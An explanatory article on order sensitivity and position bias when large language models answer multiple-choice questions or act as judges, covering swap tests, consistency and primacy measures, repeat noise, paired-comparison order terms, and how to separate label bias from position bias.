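# Order Sensitivity and Position Bias in Large Language Model Judgements

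## What it means for a judgement to depend on order

People use large language models to answer multiple-choice tests, sort documents into categories, grade the work of other models and pick candidates for a job. Each of these tasks ends in a choice, and the prompt has to list the material for that choice in some order. Order sensitivity is any change in a model's choice that comes only from reordering material whose order should not matter. Position bias is the narrower case in which a model systematically favours items in a certain place, whatever their content.

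A judge is a language model that people use to evaluate outputs. Suppose a judge receives a question with two answers, X followed by Y, and returns the verdict "the first is better". If it returns the same verdict when Y comes before X, it has contradicted itself, because the first verdict ranks X above Y and the second ranks Y above X.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. GPT-4 was asked to compare two chatbots' answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, and the prompt told it to avoid position biases. It still described whichever answer came first as more detailed and wider in range. In one order, it cited the first answer's advice on dress code, and when the answers were swapped, it cited the other answer's advice on eye contact. Each justification is plausible on its own, so anyone who ran the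 comparison only once would have had no reason to doubt it.

### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other tokens. A rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

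The picking rule is called decoding. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as taking the most probable token at every step, so greedy decoding always returns "all" in the example. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, so it returns "all" in about 44 runs out of 100.

A language model chooses between options by predicting the next token, with only a few tokens counted as answers. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". A stricter prompt lists the options as (P) Positive and (N) Negative and ends with an open bracket, which makes the model more likely to answer with one of the two letters.

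Judges work the same way but write more before answering. Zheng and colleagues' prompt asks for a short comparison and then a letter: A if assistant A's answer is better, B if assistant B's is, and C for a tie. A script outside the model then reads the letter and looks up which system's answer was in that slot to determine the winner.

The decoding method affects how a judge's lean towards one slot shows up in its verdicts. Suppose two answers, X and Y, are about equally good, and the judge gives the first slot a probability of 0.55 when X is there and 0.52 when Y is. Greedy decoding picks the first slot both times, so swapping the answers always changes the winner. With random decoding, the winner would change in about half of all swaps, but also in about half of all reruns of the identical prompt, and the changes between reruns are noise. Some evaluators keep the probabilities instead.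 *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares greedy verdicts with an average of the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

Experiments also differ in the kind of model they test. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions and suitable responses so that it follows requests. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

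### What can change places

The simplest task is multiple choice, where a question has a few options and one is correct. Classification is similar, but the options are categories that stay the same for every text. Prompts for either task may also include demonstrations, which are worked examples, and then both the options and the demonstrations can be reordered.

A judge's standard job is to compare two texts. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts these comparisons by what the judge returns. The judge may score each answer, place the pair on a single scale from a strong preference for the first to a preference for the second, or name the better one. The order of the answers can be swapped in all three formats.

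Order also seems to matter when a judge scores one text on its own, because the prompt can still contain other lists, such as the score descriptions in a rubric. *Split and Merge* leaves this setting aside, on the ground that position bias cannot arise when the judge sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rejects that assumption for judges that score with a rubric, since picking one score description from a list is a multiple-choice task. Its experiments found position bias across six judges and four datasets, and a separate effect from the order of the criteria when one prompt covers several.

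A model may also judge longer lists, for example by picking one product out of eight or ranking a set of documents by relevance. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and eight products in 40,320, so nobody tests every order of a long list.

### Permutation invariance

The ideal has an exact form. Write q for the question, s1 to sK for the K items, and c(q; s1, …, sK) for the item the model picks when the prompt lists them in that order. A permutation π is a reordering of the numbers 1 to K. A model is permutation invariant if

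c(q; sπ(1), …, sπ(K)) = c(q; s1, …, sK)

for every question and every π. Under random decoding the equivalent demand is that each item keeps the same probability of selection in every order.

Here c stands for the item itself, whatever its position. If X wins when listed first, the correct output after a swap is "the second". A judge that returns "the first" both times has chosen different items, which breaks the condition.

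Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, state a weaker condition, that a model's total performance over a dataset should stay about the same under any two orders. A model can meet this condition even if the order changes its answer to every question. On a 100-question test, for example, it might get the first 50 right in one order and the other 50 right in another, scoring 50% both times. The benchmark score might still be usable, but a job applicant judged this way would have good reason to complain. *Split and Merge* uses the strict version, which requires the verdict on each pair of answers to stay the same when they switch positions.

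Order invariance is an ideal only for material that forms a set. A dialogue is not a set, because a reply means something else if it comes before the question. Nor is a chronology, because a rash that appeared after the first dose of a drug is different evidence from a rash that appeared before it. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, describe the usual prompt as a mixture of ordered text and unordered sets. Their example asks which city is the capital of France and offers Budapest, Paris, Heidelberg and Zurich. The cities can be listed in any order, but the words of the question must stay in sequence. A model that ignored all order would be perfectly invariant and close to useless, since it could not tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "London is great, Paris is awful".

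In some lists, position may or may not be informative. Shops often put their most popular goods at the top, so a buyer who favours the top row may be sensibly treating the ranking as evidence. Experimenters can make position uninformative by shuffling the goods at random, but the prompt may not reveal that they have done so. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) shuffled eight products on a mock shopping page and, in one variant, explicitly told the models to ignore position. The models still favoured products at the top of the page.

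### From shuffled examples to inconsistent judges

Researchers first studied order sensitivity in demonstrations, the worked examples included in a prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that reordering the same few examples could move a model's accuracy from near the best known to near chance.

In 2023 researchers turned to the options and answers themselves. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work on multiple choice, in which one group found that models prefer options in particular positions and another found that they prefer particular letters. The paper adds an example in which the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answers a question correctly with the options in their published order but incorrectly with the options reversed.

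The best-known early result on judges comes from the Zheng paper, which used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
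| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Outputs in the wrong format make up the small remainder. Nearly all of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer, although Claude-v1's preference was partly due to the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants reduced its share of verdicts for the first answer to 11.2%.

The test was deliberately hard. Both answers came from the same model, and Zheng and colleagues note that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4's 35% rate of inconsistent verdicts is therefore closer to a worst case than to its rate in ordinary use.

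The paper is best known for finding that, on the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties, and the paper counts a pair as a tie whenever the swap changed GPT-4's verdict, so the 85% excludes the cases where order decided the outcome. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with the experts falls to 66%, compared with 63% among the experts themselves. Chance agreement would be 50% without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4 still compares well with the experts on both measures.

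Those judges are long obsolete, but the effect persists. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four newer judges on 1,200 swapped pairs each, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up. The direction of the bias has also become less predictable. For example, in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer.

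### Where the choices end up

Benchmark scores are the most visible use of these judgements. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, has nearly 14,000 questions with four options each, so the published order is one of 24 possible orders for every question. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that accuracy can fall when the options are reshuffled and the letters A to D stay in place. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that if two evaluations of different models list the options in different orders, part of the gap between the scores may come from the shuffling.

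Rankings based on LLM judges have the same weakness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answer shown first won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, which would benefit a system whose answers always came first. With GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 17 of 29, which could easily be due to chance, so the size of the advantage depends on the judge. In the rubric experiments, reordering the score descriptions changed the rankings and the top pick even where the average correlation with human scores hardly moved. A judge can therefore pass the usual check against human ratings even when its top pick depends on the layout of the prompt.

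Developers also use judges' verdicts in training, both to label new data and to supply rewards, the scores that steer a model towards some outputs and away from others. If the pipeline always lists one source's answers first, a judge biased towards the first position favours that source because of where its answers appear. If the pipeline shuffles the answers, the same bias becomes random error in the labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats position bias as a problem of reward design and describes a scheme that rewards verdicts for consistency across orders as well as correctness.

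In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate suited the job better. Over about 30,700 decisions, the models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favoured that position. The models also favoured female names, choosing them 56.9% of the time, but position had the larger effect. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) likewise reports position effects that are mostly stronger than gender effects. Rozado's CVs were synthetic and closely matched, so position might matter less when one applicant is clearly better, though Rozado notes that finalists for real jobs also tend to be closely matched.

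In the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one item 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner of the page, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price and keep the same share of purchases.

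## How order sensitivity is measured

The usual way to measure order sensitivity in a judge is the swap test. The judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. If the judge has to name a winner, each pair ends in one of three ways: the same answer wins both times, whichever answer is shown first wins both times, or whichever answer is shown second wins both times. Most published measures are calculated from the number of pairs with each outcome.

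Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders, and the flip rate is one minus that share. Net primacy is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins in both orders minus the share in which the second slot does. A negative value means net recency. The first-slot share is the fraction of all verdicts across both orders that go to the first slot.

Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs of answers in both orders. The table gives their results and the expected results for a judge that ignores the answers and tosses a fair coin every time.

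| | Same answer twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Consistency | Net primacy | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each of Judge 1's 60 consistent pairs produces one verdict for each slot, and each of its 30 primacy pairs produces two for the first slot, for a total of 120 first-slot verdicts out of 200. Under a forced choice, the first-slot share equals one half plus half the net primacy, so either figure can be calculated from the other.

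The two judges have the same consistency, although a system whose answers always came first would gain from Judge 1 and not from Judge 2. Net primacy shows this difference, but it can miss order sensitivity. It is zero for Judge 2, even though that judge changes its winner in 40 pairs out of 100. The flip rate is always at least as large as net primacy, because only pairs that flip can move net primacy away from zero. For example, if every pair in Rozado's hiring experiment appeared in both orders, the 63.5% share for the first-listed candidate is a net primacy of 0.27, so at least 27% of the pairs flipped, and the true figure could be much higher.

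A judge that flips a coin favours neither slot and picks the same answer in both orders for half of all pairs, so Judge 1's consistency of 0.60 is only 0.10 above guessing. The guessing level changes with the task. If "equal" is a third possible verdict, a judge that picks among the three at random is consistent a third of the time. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, also test lists of three candidates, using a cyclic permutation, a set of three orders that puts each candidate in each position once. They count a list as consistent only if the same candidate wins in all three orders, which would happen in one list out of nine with random picks.

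*Ideation Arena* (2026) swapped the order of the proposals in 500 comparisons of research proposals for each of 11 judges. Ten judges were consistent in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases, but GPT-4o was consistent in only 45.0%. If GPT-4o had to name a winner, that is below the 50% expected from random guessing and suggests a bias towards one position. If it often answered "equal", 45.0% may be better than guessing.

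### The Preference Fairness score

There are two common ways to report the direction of a bias. One divides the number of primacy pairs and the number of recency pairs each by the total number of pairs, as the MT-Bench paper did. The other divides each by the number of inconsistent pairs, which gives Judge 1 a primacy rate of 0.75. By the second method, a judge with 99 consistent pairs and one primacy pair would have a primacy rate of 1.00, even though order changed its judgement on only one pair in 100.

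Shi and colleagues find fault with both methods and propose a score that combines them. Write p for the number of primacy pairs and r for the number of recency pairs. Their raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

They then rescale the result to run from −1, for a judge that picks the first slot every time, to +1, for a judge that picks the second slot every time. But the raw score simplifies:

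(r² − p²)/(r + p) = (r − p)(r + p)/(r + p) = r − p

The weighting cancels out. Over n pairs, the raw score can range from −n to n, and rescaling by that range gives (r − p)/n, which is net primacy with the sign reversed. Judge 1 scores −0.20 and Judge 2 scores 0. The published results fit this reading, since no judge's score in the paper exceeds its share of inconsistent pairs, the maximum possible for a net difference. Llama 4 Scout reaches that maximum on one benchmark, with a consistency of 0.12 and a score of 0.88.

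A judge can therefore have a Preference Fairness of zero however often it flips, as long as the flips balance out. For longer lists, Shi and colleagues count a preference for the first position as primacy and a preference for any other position as recency. A judge that always picked the middle of three candidates would count as favouring recency. A judge picking at random would choose the second or third candidate two times out of three, so zero would no longer mean "no preference" unless the rescaling allowed for this.

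### When the judge can answer "equal"

Order sensitivity is harder to count when judges can declare a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, let eight judges do so. A stable judge should reverse its A and B verdicts after a swap and keep its ties, but the eight judges failed to do this in 31.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases where a judge contradicted itself by picking the first slot both times. It also includes cases where a judge picked the first slot once and answered "equal" once, which may only mean that it was near the border between the two verdicts.

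Suppose Judge 3 also sees 100 pairs. It picks the same answer in both orders for 60 of them. For the other 40, it picks the first slot in one order and answers "equal" in the other. Under Shi and colleagues' coding, all 40 count as both inconsistent and primacy, so consistency is 0.60 and net primacy is 0.40, double Judge 1's. If a tie counts as half a win for each slot, net primacy is 0.20, the same as Judge 1's. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, describes a lenient rule that keeps the winner when only one order returns a tie. Under that rule, all 100 pairs have a winner and Judge 3 never flips.

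It is best to report full reversals and half-flips separately. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests how noisy text changes judges' verdicts, splits its flip rate into moves from neutral to one side, from one side to neutral, and from one side to the other. It then tests whether moves away from neutral outnumber moves towards it. The same split would work equally well for swap tests, but comparing moves away from neutral with moves towards it would mean little there, since neither order is a clean baseline.

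Forbidding ties makes the counting simple again but loses some information. Suppose a judge would call a tie with probability u and pick X in a share q of the remaining cases. *BayesJudge* proves that a forced choice can produce the same share q for every value of u. Forced-choice data alone therefore cannot show how many flips come from pairs the judge would have called ties.

### Moving the correct option

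Multiple-choice questions have a known answer, so experimenters can move the correct option to A in every question, measure accuracy, and then repeat this for the other positions. The answer-moving gap is the highest of these accuracies minus the lowest. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

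| Model | Published order | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |

Measuring the gap requires a full run of the benchmark for each position. The same paper proposes another measure, RStd, which needs only one run. A label's recall is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer has that label, and RStd is the standard deviation of the recalls. The recall of A estimates what the accuracy would be if every correct answer were at A, using only the questions where it already is. RStd should therefore roughly match the standard deviation of the accuracies from the full runs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo,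 RStd is 5.5, and the four accuracies in the table have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Counting how often a model picks each letter can suggest a bias where there is none. If C is correct in 40% of the questions, a perfect model picks C 40% of the time. RStd avoids this problem, but it assumes that the correct answers are placed at random. If the hardest questions had their answer at D, recall for D would be low even if the model had no bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options and found no obvious change.

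Small samples also inflate RStd. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 67%, each recall is calculated from about 250 questions and has a standard error of 3 points, so even an unbiased model would have an RStd of around 3. On the full MMLU, chance contributes less than 1 point.

In both measures, as in net primacy, gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. Neither measure separates the effect of an option's position from that of its label, because moving an option to D also changes its letter. Both also have less room to vary as accuracy approaches 100%, which complicates comparisons between weak and strong models.

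### Subtracting repeat noise

A flip is evidence of order sensitivity only if the judge would have kept its verdict on a rerun with the same order. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of decoding, to 0 should in theory make reruns identical. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on a commercial cloud platform, and they still changed their verdicts. Two identical runs disagreed in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, and in 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suspected causes are how servers batch requests and round numbers.

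This noise is concentrated in a minority of comparisons. In a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% of the comparisons came out the same in all ten runs. On the remaining 20%, two runs disagreed 32% of the time, so the disagreement rate across all comparisons was 6.4%.

Researchers have measured repeat noise in at least three ways. Shi and colleagues use repetition stability, the share of runs that return the most common verdict, averaged over comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* subtracts that share from one and calls the result the "flip rate". Ayyagari calculates the share of all possible pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs split 7 to 3, repetition stability is 0.70, the second measure is 0.30, and Ayyagari's is 0.47, because 21 of the 45 pairs disagree. Only Ayyagari's figure is directly comparable with the flip rate from a swap test, which also compares two single runs.

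Repetition stability can also look high when there are few runs. Shi and colleagues used three per comparison, and with two possible verdicts at least two of the three must agree, so a fair coin would score 0.75 on average. Their strongest judges score above 0.95, which is convincing, but the 0.85 they report for capable judges in general is less convincing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so its average flip rate of 13.6% mixes order effects with noise.

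The effect of order can be clear when experimenters measure how often verdicts change both after a swap and after an identical rerun. With qwen3.5 as the judge in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, 60.9% of verdicts reversed after a swap and 10.5% after an identical rerun. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) asked a judge whether two scientific hypotheses were the same. Over 180 pairs, rerunning the prompt changed no decisions and swapping the order changed five, so order accounts for all five. In a second test with three versions of the prompt, swapping the order changed seven decisions under each version, but mostly in different pairs, so prompts with the same flip rate can be sensitive to order on different items.

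Subtraction has an exact meaning when the choice is forced. Let x₁ be the probability that answer X wins when it comes first, and x₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2x₁(1 − x₁) if X comes first and 2x₂(1 − x₂) if it comes second. Taking the average of those two as the repeat noise gives

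flip rate − repeat noise = (x₁ − x₂)²

The excess is the square of the shift in probability, so a large shift can produce a small excess. A judge with a flip rate of 20% and repeat noise of 16% has an excess of only 4 points, but a typical shift of 20 points in the chance that X wins. Greedy decoding can make a small shift produce a large excess. For the two nearly equal answers described earlier, the swap lowers X's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.48, which gives an excess of 0.005 under random decoding and 1 under greedy decoding.

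The reruns have to cover both orders. Suppose X wins half the time when it comes first and always when it comes second. The flip rate between orders is 50%, but two runs with X first also disagree 50% of the time. Rerunning only with X first would therefore suggest, wrongly, that order has no effect.

Equal noise in both orders also does not rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first slot would have no noise in either. In Ayyagari's second pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 80 comparisons ten times in each order, and its repeat noise was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other. Ayyagari treats this match as evidence against position bias, but it is better evidence that the same model won overall in every run. Still, as Ayyagari acknowledges, that model came from a higher tier than its rival, and a clear difference in quality can hide an order effect.

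McNemar's test shows whether the excess could be chance. For each pair of answers, the experimenter records whether the verdict changed on an identical rerun and whether it changed on a swap. Let b be the number of pairs that changed only on the swap, and c the number that changed only on the rerun. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which uses the test to see whether added cues push verdicts from right to wrong more often than the reverse, gives the formula

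χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

If there is no real difference, χ² exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Suppose Judge 2 changes its verdict on a rerun in 12 pairs, 8 of which are among the 40 that flip on a swap. Then b is 32, c is 4 and χ² is 20.25, so noise is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The same formula can test direction, with primacy pairs as b and recency pairs as c. Judge 1 scores 9.03, so its preference for one position is probably not due to chance. Judge 2 scores close to zero, so running only this test would miss its order sensitivity.

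More runs make smaller effects detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that rerunning a model typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In one of its examples, averaging 36 predictions reveals effects about a quarter the size of those detectable without averaging.

Reading x₁ and x₂ from the model's token probabilities would avoid those reruns, but this works poorly if the judge reasons before its verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the average spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on one benchmark was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the judge has written its reasoning, the verdict is nearly fixed, and the remaining uncertainty is in which reasoning it happened to write.

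### An order term

A flip rate depends on the pairs in the test as well as on the judge, since a judge is less likely to flip when one answer is much better. A paired-comparison model tries to separate the two. It gives each answer a strength u and adds a constant g for the first slot:

logit P(first chosen) = u_first − u_second + g

The logit of a probability P is log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 0.5. A positive g means primacy and a negative g means recency.

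Swapped pairs let us calculate g. The logit of the first slot winning is u_X − u_Y + g when X comes first and u_Y − u_X + g when Y comes first. Adding the two logits cancels the strengths and leaves 2g, while subtracting the second from the first leaves twice the difference in strength. Suppose the first slot wins with probability 0.80 when X is there and 0.60 when Y is. The logits are 1.39 and 0.41, so g is 0.90 and X's advantage is 0.49. Between equally strong answers, this judge would pick the first slot 71% of the time. The first result alone would not show whether X was much better or the judge was biased.

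*BayesJudge* extends the model to ties. It gives each verdict a score, and the verdict's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. When X comes first, the scores are θ + β for X, τ for a tie and −θ − β for Y, and the sign of β reverses when Y comes first. The log-odds of X against Y are therefore 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other, so β is a quarter of the difference between them, and g equals 2β. The tie score τ cancels out, so a judge's readiness to call ties does not distort the estimate.

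Real judges usually return verdicts rather than probabilities, so estimating the bias requires many pairs. In a test on synthetic data, *BayesJudge* recovered the direction of the bias but underestimated its strength, giving a β of 1.40 when the true value was 2.0.

Order sensitivity can be measured without swapping every pair. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that it is enough for the comparisons to connect all the items and contain at least one loop around which the order terms do not cancel. The shortest such loop is a swapped pair. A loop of three also works, with X shown before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, because the three logits add up to 3g, where g is the order term.

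A common design fails this condition. In Ayyagari's main experiment, every comparison on the two pairwise benchmarks put a fixed reference answer first and the candidate second. These comparisons form no loops, so g cannot be separated from the strength of the reference. If g is constant, the ranking of the candidates is still sound because the same g applies to each, but their win rates against the reference are unreliable.

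A single order term g assumes that order has the same effect in every comparison. Judge 2 would get a g of about zero, and the model would have to treat its 40 flips as random even if every rerun gave the same verdict. No finite g fits a judge that always picks the first slot. Cai and colleagues estimate a separate g for each judge. One could also estimate a separate g for each kind of task, if each has enough swapped pairs.

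## Preferring a position and preferring a label

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the first option is labeled A. A model that picks A too often may prefer the first position (position bias) or the letter A wherever it appears (label bias). Its answers alone do not show which bias it has.

In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering over research papers, the system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions. D was both the last letter and the last option, so a preference for either the letter or the position could explain the result. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) moved the correct answer to each position in a test built from Chilean teacher exams. Some models avoided D, but the paper notes that its design cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.

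Shuffling the options does not separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the label A if the letters stay in sequence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which 43 models favoured A even when the options came in random order. The random order rules out that the options under A were better, but the option labelled A still came first.

Suppose a model scores each option by adding up three preferences, for its content, its position and its label:

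score = c(option) + p(position) + t(label)

In an ordinary question, each label always appears in the same position, so only the sum of the two preferences, p + t, affects the answers. Adding 1 to the preference for first place and subtracting 1 from the preference for the letter A would leave every answer the same. To tell the two preferences apart, an experimenter has to reorder, replace or remove the letters.

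### Reordering options under fixed letters

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) was an early demonstration that option order matters. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five tasks with three to five options per question. They used the correct answers to look for the orders that helped and hurt each model most. The table gives accuracy in percent, from the worst orders to the best.

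| Task | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 |
| Common sense | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 |
| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 |
| High school chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 |

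The gaps run from 13 to 74 points, but no single reordering of a test lowers the score by that much. The gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in one order and wrong in another, and those orders can differ from question to question. The answer-moving gap is usually far smaller. Guessing also widens the range. A model that guessed afresh in each of 24 orders would almost always get a question right in at least one order and wrong in at least one other, so its gap would be close to 100 points. Guessing probably explains much of InstructGPT's result on algebra, where it was barely better than chance.

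Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that a model first narrows the options to two or three, and that position then determines which one it picks. They asked the models to rank the options by probability. Placing the top two at opposite ends of the list usually strengthened the effect, and placing them next to each other weakened it. But the experiments moved the text of the options while the letters stayed fixed, so the options at opposite ends were also the ones labelled A and E. The results would look the same if the models preferred certain letters and had no preference among positions.

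### Scrambling the letters and removing them

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues argue that the letters are the main cause. Their evidence comes from 20 models and three benchmarks: MMLU, the school science test ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA. Llama 30B shows the bias most clearly. Its MMLU score differs by 27 points depending on whether the correct answers are at A or at D. On 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct 250 times, it picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C instead, picking it 32.3% of the time.

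Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in letter preferences among models of different sizes trained on the same data. This is evidence against the idea that models learn these preferences from training data in which some letters are correct more often. Examples in the prompt could also change the preference. On MMLU, Llama 30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five.

To find the cause, the researchers scrambled the letters in one test, so that a list might read B, D, A, C down the page. In another, they removed the letters and asked the model for the option itself. They also tried other symbols in their usual order. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with RStd (the spread of the recalls) in percentage points.

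| Labels | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Scrambled letters | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 84.9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0 | 83.1 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 82.4 |

The inference from the MMLU results has five steps.

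1. The uneven recalls come from a preference for letters, a preference for positions, or both.
2. Scrambling puts each letter in every position about equally often. A preference for positions would then affect all four letters alike and could not make their recalls differ.
3. The recalls still differ almost as much as before, with an RStd of 5.1 against 5.5, so the model must have a preference for letters.
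4. Without letters, only a preference for positions can remain.
5. RStd then falls to 1.0, so the preference for positions must be weak.

An RStd of 1.0 is about what chance alone produces on MMLU, so there is almost no remaining bias to explain. Within the limits of this design, the evidence that letters affect this model more than positions do looks strong.

### How much weight the inference can bear

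The scrambling test is good evidence for a label bias but provides little evidence about position. If the two preferences add up, the four recalls under ordinary labels differ by the sum of a letter effect and a position effect. With a spread of 5.5 for the sum and 5.1 for the letters, the spread due to positions could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.6. It would be large if the two preferences pulled in opposite directions and mostly cancelled. Sorting the scrambled answers by position instead of by letter would measure the position effect directly.

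The claim that positions matter little therefore rests on the removal test, which takes the labels out of the prompt but also changes how the models answer. Without letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option instead of a single letter, and the researchers compared its answer with the correct option. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of the letters. Either the new prompt or the new method of answering could have reduced the bias.

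Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, compared scoring methods on 11 models. One method, hybrid scoring, keeps the usual prompt with lettered options but picks the option whose text is most probable. Bias was generally lower than when they scored the letters, so changing how the answer is read can reduce bias even when the letters stay in the prompt.

This partly supports Zheng and colleagues, who define the bias by the probability a model gives to letters as answers. But a preference for positions might also weaken when the model has to reproduce an option's text, because it then has to go back to the options. The removal test would wrongly count that reduction as a letter effect.

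In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) varied the labels and the method of answering separately. They wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options, and marked one option as correct, so an unbiased model should score 25%. When they moved the correct answer to a given position, they also moved it there in the five demonstrations, which gave the models a pattern to copy. When the options had letters and the models answered with a letter, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some reached 95%. Replacing the letters with dashes, while still asking for a letter, brought scores only part of the way down to chance. Asking for the option's full text instead brought six models close to chance when the options had letters, and eight when they had dashes.

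The method of answering therefore mattered more than the printed labels. However, the experiment mostly measures how readily models copy a pattern from demonstrations, and the main tests by Zheng and colleagues used no demonstrations. The experiment shows that removing letters and changing the answer format are separate interventions, but not how much of the drop from 5.5 to 1.0 each would explain.

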